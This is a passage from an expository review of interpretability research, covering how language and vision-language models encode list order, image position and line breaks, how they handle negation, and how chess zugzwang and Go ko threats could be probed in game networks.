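| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful because a token can draw only on earlier tokens. In "Ann loves pie", the activation for "Ann" can't contain anything about pie, which comes later. To answer "Who loves pie?", a model therefore can't search for a name marked with pie, but it can follow a pointer to Ann that it stored at the word "pie".

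An answer of "pie" in the test above could also mean that the experimenter had copied over the finished answer instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by making the second prompt's answer "cod", a word that does not occur in the first. At the layer they were studying, the model did not answer "cod". One would expect this if the activation held a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to in the first prompt. One layer later the model did answer "cod", so by then the activation contained the word itself.

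In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right one, so the model still had a rough idea of the place. The researchers described the mixture with a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\mathrm{lex}}\,\mathbf 1[i=i_L]+w_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\mathbf 1[i=i_R]$$

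The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on where $i_P$ is in the list. The other two terms are spikes at $i_L$ and $i_R$. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the formula scored 0.95 against the model's predictions. A version with only a sharp positional term scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

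The U-shape and the mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The study covers ten tasks, but seven of the nine models were tested on only two. Filler sentences between the groups made the positional signal even vaguer. With 10,000 tokens of filler, it nearly vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

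These results limit what one can conclude from Zhou's transfer tests. A pointer to "pie" or a search for Ann finds no match in a new list that mentions neither, so moving activations between lists with different words can reveal only the order code, not how much the model normally relies on it. Zhou's analysis of lists with the same names is more informative. Once the order of the fact was known, knowing the person added at most 0.10 to the share of variation explained, so order does seem to dominate for four facts. The two studies differ about the end of the list, where Zhou found only a slight recovery. But Zhou's lists had at most eight facts, and Zhou added an averaged difference, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues transplanted whole activations.

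### Order in the attention heads

If a question leads to a fact by its order, some attention head should match the two on that basis. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for the directions in which this happens. They used prompts with nine pairs such as "the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about where one of the things is. For a given head, they compared the query at the last token with the keys of the boxes:

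$$\Delta C=\mathbb E\left[qk^\top\mid\text{same order}\right]-\mathbb E\left[qk^\top\mid\text{different order}\right]$$

The first average is taken over boxes in the same place in the list as the item in question, and the second is taken over the other boxes. Anything that does not depend on order should cancel in the difference, $\Delta C$. The few directions that account for 99% of $\Delta C$ form the subspace in which the head matches items by order.

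In Llama-3.1-8B this subspace usually had two or three dimensions, while the one for the identity of the word had nine or ten. Exchanging the order coordinates between the keys of the correct box and another box moved some of the head's attention to the other box. Exchanging the word coordinates as well moved most of the attention, whereas exchanging coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The positional and lexical mechanisms therefore operate in the same heads. The experiment measured only attention, not the model's answers.

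Two or three dimensions are few for nine list positions, which fits Zhou's finding that later addresses lie close together. But Zhou measured the residual stream and this study measured queries and keys, so the agreement is only suggestive.

### Keeping track of a line

A model also has to track layout when it continues a document with a fixed line width, because it must start a new line before a word that wouldn't fit. Tokens vary in length, so the token index doesn't show how many characters the line already contains.

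*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides when to break a line of text. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running total along a curve in a low-dimensional space. Sparse features each cover a stretch of the curve, and the researchers compare them to place cells, the neurons in animals' brains that respond to particular locations. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate the distance to the edge, and the model arranges these estimates so that a linear boundary separates breaking the line from continuing it. Interventions supported this account, and certain sequences of characters disrupted the count in a way the researchers liken to visual illusions.

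This is a clear case of a learned code for position, because nobody gives the model a character count. This position is also a kind of number, and the curve resembles Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix for numerals, though the two may lie along different directions.

### Objects in pictures

A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, which turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes these together with the tokens of the question. To answer "What colour is the shape to the left of the star?", the model has to track which colour belongs to which object. Language models do something similar for text using binding IDs, vectors that mark an entity and its attribute as a pair (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023).

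Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses an object's place in the image to retrieve its colour and shape. While the model described a picture one object at a time, its activation first represented where the next object was, most clearly around layer 19, and only later what the object looked like. Attention heads in layers 18 to 21 computed the place, and heads mainly in layers 21 to 27 used it to retrieve the features.

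To test this, they computed the average difference between the keys for two places:

$$D_{A\to B}=\mathbb E_x\left[k_B(x)-k_A(x)\right]$$

Here $k_A(x)$ is the average key of the patches at place $A$ in picture $x$. Adding $D_{A\to B}$ to the keys of one object and subtracting it from those of the other should swap the positions that the later heads use for the two objects. When the researchers did this in layers 21 to 28 and asked for the colour of one shape, the model gave the other shape's colour 93 to 99% of the time.

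These place tags also affect accuracy. In pictures with 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when the objects were easy to tell apart and 59% when many shared colours or shapes. Replacing the activation in the harder pictures with the average for the same place in the easier ones raised accuracy to 70%, so poor place tags account for about half of the difference.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, investigated where the tags come from in five models from three families, mostly using rows or columns of three objects. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they moved the last token's activation from a question about one row of coloured squares to a question about another. When they moved it between layers 20 and 22, the model answered with the colour of the square in the corresponding place in the second row. When they moved it after layer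 22, the model gave the colour from the first row. Zhou's transplants between lists of facts show the same pattern, transferring a place at earlier layers and its content at later ones.

Most of the information came from the vision encoder, and it extended beyond the objects into the background. Probes trained on the objects' patches also gave consistent answers on background patches, in strips lined up with each object. Swapping only the patches of the left and right squares did not reliably change the model's answer, but swapping the whole strips did. When the researchers removed the encoder's order information, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance. The language model had rebuilt some of the order itself in its middle layers.

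The same probe directions seem to work in different kinds of picture. Cui and colleagues added them to the visual tokens of photographs in which the model had confused left and right or above and below. This corrected 40% of the errors in Gemma-3-4B and 54% in Qwen2-VL-2B, while random directions corrected 10% and 13%. Directions from horizontal probes corrected 33% of the vertical errors, nearly as many as those from vertical probes, which corrected 35%. The researchers conclude that both axes share an ordering code. But they added the directions to every visual token, including those that showed no object, so the intervention doesn't specify which object is on the left. Exchanging horizontal and vertical places would be better evidence of a shared code.

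How much of all this is learned? Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, provide a partial answer. They placed objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid and recorded the activation for the object's name in the question, such as "dog". From this they computed a tag for each cell:

$$\Delta(i,j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi(o;i,j)-\bar\phi(o)\right]$$

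The activation for object $o$ in cell $(i,j)$ is $\phi(o;i,j)$, and its average over all cells is $\bar\phi(o)$. Subtracting $\bar\phi(o)$ from $\phi(o;i,j)$ and averaging the result over the $N$ objects leaves a tag for the position alone. Steering 11 models with these tags reversed their left-right judgements in just under 65% of cases for the median model, compared with 29.5% for noise of the same size.

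The tags are mostly a linear transformation of the positional encodings that the designers supply. A three-dimensional fit explained about 85% or more of their variance, so the coordinates mostly do not come from training. The models did learn to copy the dog's coordinates from the image to the word "dog" and to use them there. Kang and colleagues found similar tags for time in models that process video.

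### Whether text and space share a code

For both order of mention and place in an image, the model computes a place that doesn't depend on the content, then retrieves the content from that place. The depth is also about the same in related models. The ordinal vector works in layers 18 to 22 of Qwen2.5-7B, and the exchange between rows of squares works in layers 20 to 22 of Qwen2-VL-7B.

This suggests a similar procedure but doesn't show that the two kinds of position share coordinates or even geometry. None of these studies compared them directly, and apparently no other published experiment has. Leela can't be used to test whether squares on a board share either one, because it doesn't process text or photographs.

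A simple, direct test would be to compute the ordinal vector for "first to second" in a vision-language model from written lists, then add it while the model answers a question about the colour of the leftmost of three squares. If the answer changed to the colour of the middle square, a vector computed from text would have worked unchanged on an image.

Even then, the shared code might represent order in the input rather than spatial position. Vision-language models usually receive image patches row by row from top to bottom, and left to right within each row, so the model might be treating the squares as the first, second and third items in a sequence. The same explanation might apply to the result that horizontal probes correct vertical errors. To rule it out, the experimenter would have to feed in the patches in a different order while keeping the row and column assigned to each one.

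## Negation: a shared signal that is not reliably obeyed

Unlike position, negation can apply to any subject. It is an operator: it takes any content and returns its complement, which is everything under discussion that the content leaves out. If $U$ is the set of things under discussion and $Y$ is the part of it that has some property, then

$$\neg Y = U\setminus Y,\qquad \neg(\neg Y)=Y$$

Among animals, "not an amphibian" covers dogs, eagles and every other animal that isn't an amphibian. Under the second equation, negating twice restores the original content.

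An opposite is narrower than a complement. Cold is the opposite of hot, but "not hot" also includes lukewarm. Absence is a fact about a particular place, such as there being no dog in a photograph, and a network can register it with a detector for that one thing. Refusal is an act that an assistant can perform without negating anything, and writing "Madrid is not in France" involves no refusal. Falsehood also differs from negation, since some probes for truth work on plain statements but fail on negated ones.

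A network that plays Othello can detect empty squares without having a general negation operator. Each square holds the player's stone, the opponent's stone or nothing. If a probe finds a direction for empty squares, one could call it "not occupied", but it applies to only one kind of content. A negation operator would also have to turn "the player's stone" into "the opponent's stone or nothing" and "legal move" into "illegal move", and applying it twice would have to restore the original.

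A steering vector can't be the whole negation operator either. Adding Nguyen and colleagues' negation vector $d$ to an activation $h$ moves it from positive towards negative. Adding it again gives $h+2d$, which is even further from $h$, whereas a second negation should return the activation to $h$. A direction can signal that a clause is negated, but other parts of the network must compute the consequences. The experiments below each add or remove a single negation, so they test the signal and its effects but not whether two negations cancel.

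### Suppression and construction

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Language Models Process Negation* why negation is harder for a network than recalling a fact. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely, and the network can add up their contributions. "Not" can go with any concept and its effect depends on what it negates, so it makes no particular answer more likely.

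They compare two possible mechanisms, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which raises the scores of suitable answers such as mammals.

Suppression resembles the complement in the definition, since it starts with a set and removes part of it. Construction may produce only part of the complement. For "not a gas", for example, the researchers found a representation that favoured "solid". This is enough to give a correct answer, but "solid" is closer to an opposite than to the complement, which would also include liquids.

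### Models that respond to "not" and still get it wrong

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions, partly with the help of GPT-4, and put each into four wordings. Every negated prompt had a positive partner with "indeed" in place of "not", as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". Each pair came with one correct answer for the positive prompt, $y_+$ (here "frog"), and one for the negated prompt, $y_-$ ("dog"). The researchers measured the difference between the scores of the two words,

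$$\Delta(P)=\ell_P(y_-)-\ell_P(y_+)$$

where $\ell_P(y)$ is the score the model gives the word $y$ after prompt $P$. The model is right on a negated prompt $P_-$ if $\Delta(P_-)>0$. It is sensitive to the negation if $\Delta(P_-)>\Delta(P_+)$, meaning that "not" moves the scores in the right direction.

A model can be sensitive to negation and still answer incorrectly. Suppose "frog" scores 6 points more than "dog" after the positive prompt and 2 points more after the negated one. The scores are logarithmic, so "frog" goes from about 400 times as likely as "dog" to about 7 times as likely, but the model still answers "frog".

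The table shows results for six models of about 7 billion parameters each, all trained only to continue text. The last column gives the accuracy on negated prompts when the researchers switched off attention in the later layers.

| Model | Positive prompts | Negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
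| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Sensitivity is an undemanding measure because it counts any shift in the right direction, however small. Some of the shift may also come from the word "indeed", which could make "frog" more likely in the positive prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that the shift was much smaller for randomly chosen pairs of answers, but this doesn't rule out an effect of "indeed".

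Zhou and colleagues argue that models with an accuracy near 50% are biased towards the positive answer rather than guessing between two words. In saved versions of OLMo-2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then recovered, although the scores were already sensitive to "not" early on.

They attribute the bias to shortcut heads, attention heads in the middle and later layers that promote words associated with "amphibian" even when "not" comes before it. To test this, they let the last token attend only to itself and the prompt's first token from a given layer onwards. Between 64 and 80% of its attention already went to those two tokens, so this is a fairly mild way of switching heads off. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in every model, and accuracy on positive prompts changed little.

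However, this recovered only about a fifth to two fifths of the gap between positive and negated prompts, even with the best layer for each model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a more selective intervention might recover more. Their results are good evidence that shortcut heads contribute to the errors, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

### The evidence for construction

Zhou and colleagues then traced the negation through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation at "amphibian" whether "not" or "indeed" preceded it. In Llama, attention around layer 14 then carried information about the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. Switching off attention there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, but switching it off around layer 17 improved accuracy, which is consistent with shortcut heads at that depth.

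The researchers used a method called the logit lens to estimate which words the attention layers' outputs made more or less likely. It compares those outputs with the list of numbers the model stores for each word in its vocabulary. For "not in Asia" the outputs raised the likelihood of "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they raised that of "inland". Another language model then labelled the ten words raised most and the ten lowered most in each of nine layers. In more than 80% of examples, at least one raised word fitted the negated phrase. In more than 30%, at least one lowered word was related to the concept being negated.

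Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction. But the comparison itself favours construction, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than are closely related to Asia. A chance baseline for each count would help, but the main text gives none.

Sparse autoencoders provide some further evidence. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows". But features of this kind were found for only 8 of about 20 examples inspected by hand. The case for construction is therefore plausible, but the ratio of 80 to 30 doesn't measure how much each mechanism contributes to the answer.

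### One signal for six kinds of question

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions from six benchmarks, two each for factual knowledge, logical reasoning and questions about pictures, and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Examples include "What is not the capital of India?", "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" and, with a photograph, "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" After removing unclear questions, they had 105,048 pairs.

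When the eight models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated the same answer after the negation was added in 37 to 71% of cases, averaged over the benchmarks. Gemma-3-27B did best and Llama-3.1-8B worst. Of two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 40% of its answers and GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 52%. When a model changed its answer, it nearly always gave one of the right kind, such as another city.

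A question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" is odd, and a model that answers "Madrid" may be responding to what the person probably meant. Some of the repetition may therefore not be a failure to process "not". But this wouldn't easily explain why repetition also depended on which answer the model tended to give to negated questions, a result discussed below.

To find the signal, the researchers computed an average difference between negated and original questions, as Nguyen and colleagues did for their negation vector, using the last token of each prompt. They did this for each benchmark and then averaged the six results:

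$$d=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the average difference for benchmark $k$. In Gemma-3-12B, the differences for individual pairs had an average cosine of 0.853 with $d$ at layer 22. If the six $d_k$ had been perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between $d$ and each $d_k$ would have been only $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41.

But 0.853 may overstate the agreement. Nguyen and colleagues studied the same model and found that one of the thousands of numbers in an activation made up 84 to 93% of the squared length of their negation directions. That number raised the average cosine between directions from different languages from 0.67 to 0.97, yet setting it to zero hardly changed what the directions did. Yoon and colleagues describe no correction for such a number, but they took their activations from a different place in the prompt, so it is unclear whether it affected their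 result.

Subtracting $d$ from the last token's activation gives causal evidence. It restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where Gemma-3-12B had successfully changed its answer. At a neighbouring layer, the rate was 41.8%, compared with 4.6% when nothing was subtracted. In Gemma-3-4B, the rate rose from 13.8% to 40.1%. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3.5-9B, with a rise from 1.1% to 11.6%. Llama-3.1-8B showed no effect at the layer reported (19.6% before and 19.7% after), but that layer was not the best one for Llama. On the two factual benchmarks, subtracting $d$ at layer 14 moved Llama's preference about a fifth of the way back to the original answer.

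Yoon and colleagues report no test that computes the signal from one benchmark and removes it on another. Because $d$ is an average over all six benchmarks, it contains part of each one's own direction. The high cosine suggests that the benchmarks share coordinates, but a direct test would compute the signal from, say, factual questions alone and remove it on questions about pictures. One could then use the normalised recovery described earlier to compare its effect with that of the signal computed from the picture questions.

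### A default answer instead of a complement

Yoon and colleagues also examined how the later layers of Gemma-3-12B respond to the signal. Some attention heads reduce their attention to words such as "Spain" that help retrieve "Madrid". In one head, the share of attention on these words fell from 36.3% in the original question to 8.6% in the negated one. Other heads support the general category, here cities, and certain MLP neurons raise particular candidates within it, such as "Paris".

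These candidates tend to be the same even when the original answers differ, whereas a true complement depends on what is being negated. If a model's usual answer to "What is not the capital of …?" is "Paris", it will be right about Spain and wrong about France. In Gemma-3-12B, the answer changed in 53.2% of cases when the original answer differed from the model's most common answer to negated questions, but in only 34.2% when the two were the same. The same pattern appeared in 42 of the 44 model-benchmark combinations tested.

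Training a model to obey negation can produce misleadingly good results. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B on negated factual questions, each paired with an acceptable alternative answer. The model then changed its answer on 96.8% of new factual questions. But within a given category, it gave its most frequent answer about 92% of the time. When that was also the answer it had to avoid, it changed its answer in only 18.8% of cases, a lower rate than before the training.

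A second training method worked better. It strengthened the change that negation already made to the model's scores, with a larger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer. Training used only factual questions from one benchmark, but the rate of changed answers on the other five, whose questions were mostly about pictures, rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. This suggests that the tasks share at least part of the process, although the model may have learned a general habit of avoiding its first answer.

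The components are only partly shared across relations. For each relation, such as "capital of", Yoon and colleagues listed the 256 neurons that contributed most to the alternative answer. On average, 21.5% of them were also among the top 256 for all relations together. By chance, the overlap would be less than 0.1%, so the relations do share some neurons, but most neurons on each list are specific to one relation or a few. This would make sense if the signal is general and the alternatives it leads to are stored separately for cities, sports and religions.

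### Where the two accounts differ

In both studies, information about "not" first reaches a neighbouring phrase, such as "an amphibian" or "the capital of", and then passes to the end of the prompt in the middle layers. The studies disagree about what happens next and why models so often fail to obey the negation.

Zhou and colleagues attribute negation mainly to construction, whereas Yoon and colleagues describe the model as suppressing the original answer and raising a default. The different prompts may explain much of this disagreement. "An animal that is not an amphibian" names the category to exclude, so the model can combine "not" with "amphibian" directly. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid, so the model would have to recall Madrid before it could exclude it. In Yoon and colleagues' account, the model weakens that recall instead.

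The methods differ too. The 80% and 30% figures come from counting words that the attention outputs would raise or lower, whereas Yoon and colleagues changed the activity of neurons and measured the effect on the answer. Doubling the response to negation of 256 neurons selected for favouring the alternative made the original answer nearly 4,000 times less likely on average, and made the alternative about three times less likely. These neurons therefore acted mainly by suppressing the original answer.

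Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcut heads in later layers, which override a working negation mechanism. Yoon and colleagues find that the mechanism itself is too weak. In failed cases, the attention head mentioned above still reduced its attention to the answer-related words, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

These explanations could overlap. A head that still retrieves "Madrid" because negation hasn't suppressed it enough would also look like a shortcut head. But when Yoon and colleagues removed what five such heads contributed in failed cases, the model still repeated its answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the response of the 256 neurons reduced this to 58.6%. Zhou and colleagues switched off all late attention, so the fairest comparison would be to do the same in Yoon and colleagues' failed cases.

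The role of individual heads may also depend on the text. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) found a small group of heads, mostly in layers 4 to 6, that affected how GPT-2 Small responded to negation. On sentences made from templates, switching these heads off changed a measure of this response in the same direction for "never", "doesn't", "cannot" and other forms. On a separate set of 360 sentence pairs, switching off the same heads had a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

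### One direction in several languages

Languages mark negation differently. English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, French puts "ne" and "pas" on either side of the verb, and Vietnamese puts "không" before the verb. Nguyen and colleagues, whose English-to-Vietnamese experiment appears above, computed a separate negation direction for each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese in six models, then applied each direction to the other three languages.

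The direction computed from English worked in all four models. Depending on the model and the language, it added negation to the translation in 48 to 100% of cases and removed it in 77 to 99%. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, it added negation in at least 93% of cases and removed it in at least 88% in each of the three other languages. Transfer between some languages was weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction computed from French removed negation in only 43% of English sentences and 49% of Chinese ones.

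After correcting for the single large number in the Gemma models, the cosines between the languages' directions were 0.48 to 0.82, so the directions are similar but not identical. Shared words can't explain this similarity, because the languages use different words for "not", though they might explain Hu and colleagues' results for numerals. The similarity is also unlikely to come from the model preparing its output, because the English direction stayed almost the same, with cosines of about 0.99, when the researchers changed the language the model was translating into.

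They also looked for single sparse autoencoder features with the same effect, choosing one feature per model based on its performance on English. The table gives the range across languages, first for adding negation and then for removing it. The new languages were Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. The natural sentences were longer ones in the four original languages.

| Test | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
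|---|---|---|---|
| English direction, new languages | 97–100% / 94–99% | 98–100% / 95–99% | 86–98% / 88–95% |
| English direction, natural sentences | 91–95% / at least 99% | 84–88% / 98–99% | 58–86% / 65–95% |
| One feature, original languages | 91–97% / 91–96% | 93–99% / 94–98% | 72–90% / 57–92% |

A language model judged the results for the natural sentences. It was slightly more lenient than human judges, so the rates in that row may be a little high.

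One feature was enough to control negation in each model. Gemma's feature responded mainly to the negation words themselves, Llama's to other words in negated contexts, and Qwen's to both. Llama's feature responded less often in Vietnamese, where its effect was also weakest.

Brinkmann and colleagues reported features associated with negation in two language models in 2025, but found only weak sharing between languages. According to Nguyen and colleagues, that study did not test whether the features had any causal effect. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A feature may respond mostly to English sentences and still have the right effect when an experimenter adds its direction to a French one. A sparse autoencoder may also split negation into several features, each for certain languages. Nguyen and colleagues chose the feature that worked best for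 English, so their result shows that a shared feature exists in each of three models, not that most negation features are shared.

The direction may also cover more than explicit negation. The six models translated 44 of the negated Chinese sentences with English words such as "unwilling" instead of "not". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68.2% of these cases, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want". In another case, "rarely" became "often". "Often" is an opposite of "rarely" and means more than "not rarely", so the direction may represent something broader than negation, such as whether a statement is positive or negative in tone or form.

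Translation is also an easy test of negation. The model has to notice a negation and reproduce it in another language, but it doesn't have to work out what the negation excludes. The near-perfect rates are therefore evidence that languages share the signal, and they don't conflict with the high error rates on "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Nguyen and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both studied Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, so it should be fairly easy to add the negation direction from translation to "What is the capital of Spain?" and see whether the model avoids "Madrid". If it did, the two tasks would share coordinates and a causal role. Neither study reports this experiment.

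### Pictures and program code

On the two of Yoon and colleagues' benchmarks that combine text with pictures, Gemma-3-12B changed its answer in 58.3% and 44.4% of cases, compared with 31.1 to 58.1% on the four text benchmarks. Negation was therefore about as unreliable with pictures as without them. But the word "not" was always in the typed question, and the picture supplied only what it applied to, such as the colour of a shirt. The results support the idea that one signal works on content from both sources, but they don't cover negation expressed by a picture itself.

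Pictures seldom express negation, since a photograph without a dog shows only absence. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which models based on CLIP, a system that matches pictures with captions, had difficulty distinguishing negated captions. The bar across a no-smoking sign may be the closest visual equivalent of "not". One could test whether a model interprets such a sign as allowing smoking after the negation direction found in text is subtracted.

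Program code would be a better test of the full definition. In Python, `not ready` is true exactly when `ready` is false, and `not not ready` has the same truth value as `ready`. The meaning is unambiguous, and the answer is always true or false, so a model can't succeed by giving a default answer like "Paris". None of the four studies used program code, so they provide no evidence that "not" in English and `not` in Python share a direction.

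An experimenter could add the negation direction computed from English sentences to the activations for `if ready:` while the model predicts what a short program prints. If the model then predicted the output of `if not ready:`, the English signal would have worked in code. Adding the same direction to `if not ready:` could then test whether the signal is an operator or only marks negation. An operator should make the model predict the output of `if ready:`, while a marker should leave the prediction unchanged.

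## Zugzwang and ko threats: what ties a concept to one game

Unlike "not", the terms "zugzwang" and "ko threat" are rarely used outside chess and Go, but what they describe may also occur in other games. It therefore helps to work out exactly what each concept consists of before asking how a network represents it.

### Zugzwang

A chess player has to move on every turn. Having the move is nearly always an advantage, but in a few positions every legal move worsens the player's position. In *On numbers and endgames*, Elkies defines zugzwang as a position in which one side loses or draws but would have done better if allowed to pass.

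Suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. (Letters give the column, and numbers give the row, counted from White's side.) The pawns block each other. Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the enemy pawn.

If it is White's turn, only the king can move. It can't take the pawn on e5, which Black's king protects, or go to f4, which that pawn attacks. Its other moves, to e6, f6, g4, g5 or g6, all leave the pawn on e4 unprotected. Black's king takes that pawn and then helps the pawn on e5 reach the last row and become a queen. If it is Black's turn, Black's king can go only to c3, c4, c5, d3 or e3, and White takes the pawn on e5 and wins in the same way. Whoever has to move loses, and chess players call this position the trébuchet.

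Let $v_W(P)$ be White's result from position $P$ with best play if White moves first, and $v_B(P)$ White's result if Black moves first, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A single pass would help the player whose turn it is if

$$v_W(P)<v_B(P)$$

In the trébuchet these values are 0 and 1. Every position that meets the condition is a mutual zugzwang, because each player would rather the other moved.

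Players also use "zugzwang" for one-sided cases. Black may have to give way if it is Black's turn, while White could make a harmless waiting move if it were White's turn. A single pass would not save Black, but an unlimited right to pass might. A researcher labeling positions for a probe has to decide whether to include these cases.

Many chess programs calculate what would happen after a pass. In null-move pruning, the program gives the turn to the opponent and searches a few moves ahead. If the position is still good enough for the player who passed, the program skips the full search, assuming that the best legal move would be even better. That assumption fails in zugzwang. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) continues the search at slightly reduced depth rather than skipping it. If passing reaches the required value and no legal move does, the program treats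 the position as zugzwang and searches again at full depth.

This procedure could supply labels for a probe without specifying any arrangement of pieces, but the labels would be only as good as the search. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's test suites also omitted positions in which either side had only a king and pawns. Zugzwang is most common in such endings, so their results give little idea of how many cases the method would find.

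### Ko and a ko fight

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling its last liberty, which is an empty intersection next to the group.

Suppose Black has stones on c4, d3 and d5, White has stones on d4, e3, e5 and f4, and e4 is empty. White's stone on d4 has one liberty, e4, so Black can play there and capture it. Black's stone on e4 then has one liberty too, at d4. If White recaptured at once, the board would look as it did before Black's capture, and the two players could repeat these captures forever. This is a ko, and the ko rule forbids the immediate recapture.

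White therefore has to play somewhere else first. A ko threat is a move elsewhere that Black can't safely ignore. Once Black answers, the board has changed and White may recapture. Black then faces the same ban and needs a ko threat of its own.

In the fight below, the outcome of the ko determines whether stones worth 30 points are captured. White has two ko threats and Black has one, and a player who ignored any of them would lose more than 30 points.

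| Move | Player | Action | White's threats left | Black's threats left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | Plays e4 and captures d4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | White | Makes a threat elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Black | Answers it | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | White | Plays d4 and captures e4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Black | Makes a threat elsewhere | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | White | Answers it | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Black | Plays e4 and captures d4 | 1 | 0 |
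| 8 | White | Makes a threat elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Black | Answers it | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | White | Plays d4 and captures e4 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | Black | Has no threat, so plays elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | White | Fills e4 and ends the ko | 0 | 0 |

Because Black captured first, White needed more threats than Black to win. With one each, White would have had nothing to play at move 8. The size of the threats also matters. If White's first threat had been worth only 10 points, Black would have ignored it and filled d4, gaining 30 points and losing 10. In return for losing the ko, Black gets two moves in a row elsewhere on the board, at moves 11 and 13.

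### General parts

A ko threat combines a ban on repetition, a place elsewhere on the board, a forced reply and a count of threats. None of these is unique to Go. "Elsewhere" is a relation between positions, and the count is a number. Zugzwang also has general parts: all the legal moves, a comparison of their results, and what would happen if the other player had to move.

A concept can apply to fewer things than the concepts it combines. The concept of a leap year uses division and counting, which apply to almost anything, but only years can be leap years. Similarly, a ko threat can be specific to Go even if each of its parts occurs in many other games.

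A Go network may not need a separate representation of the ko fight as a whole. It could represent White's count of threats along one direction and Black's along another, and compare them only when choosing a move. A linear probe could then predict who will win the ko from the difference between the two counts, so its success would not show that the network has a feature for ko fights.

An interchange intervention could test the parts separately. Go players also count liberties, for instance when two groups race to capture each other. An experimenter could look for the subspace that holds the liberty count in such a race, then replace its contents during a ko fight. If the network then played as though it had a different number of threats, it would be using a shared count inside a concept specific to Go.

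### Changing one rule

If chess allowed players to pass, both players in the trébuchet would do so and the game would be a draw. The pieces would be on the same squares, but there would be no zugzwang. A feature that still responded to the position would be tracking the pattern of pieces, while one that stopped responding would seem to track the disadvantage of having to move.

The experimenter can't run this experiment on an ordinary chess network just by changing the rule, because the network's input includes the board and perhaps some recent history, but no list of rules. The same input would produce the same activations under either rule, so no feature could become inactive. The experimenter would have to train a network on both versions of chess, with an extra input to indicate whether passing is legal. A language model could be given the new rule in its prompt, although it might not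 use it.

Spare moves can be used to test an existing network. Elkies places a trébuchet on one side of the board and adds pawns on other files. A player who has a free pawn move can make it instead of moving the king, so that player is no longer in zugzwang even though the four pieces of the trébuchet haven't moved. A good comparison would use the same number of extra pawns in both conditions but block them in one, so that the amount of material didn't reveal whether the player was in zugzwang.

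The reverse test changes the arrangement of pieces but keeps its role, here mutual zugzwang. *Higher Nimbers in pawn endgames on large chessboards* analyses endgames in which seven pieces, rather than four, are locked in a mutual zugzwang. A feature that represents the role should respond to both arrangements.

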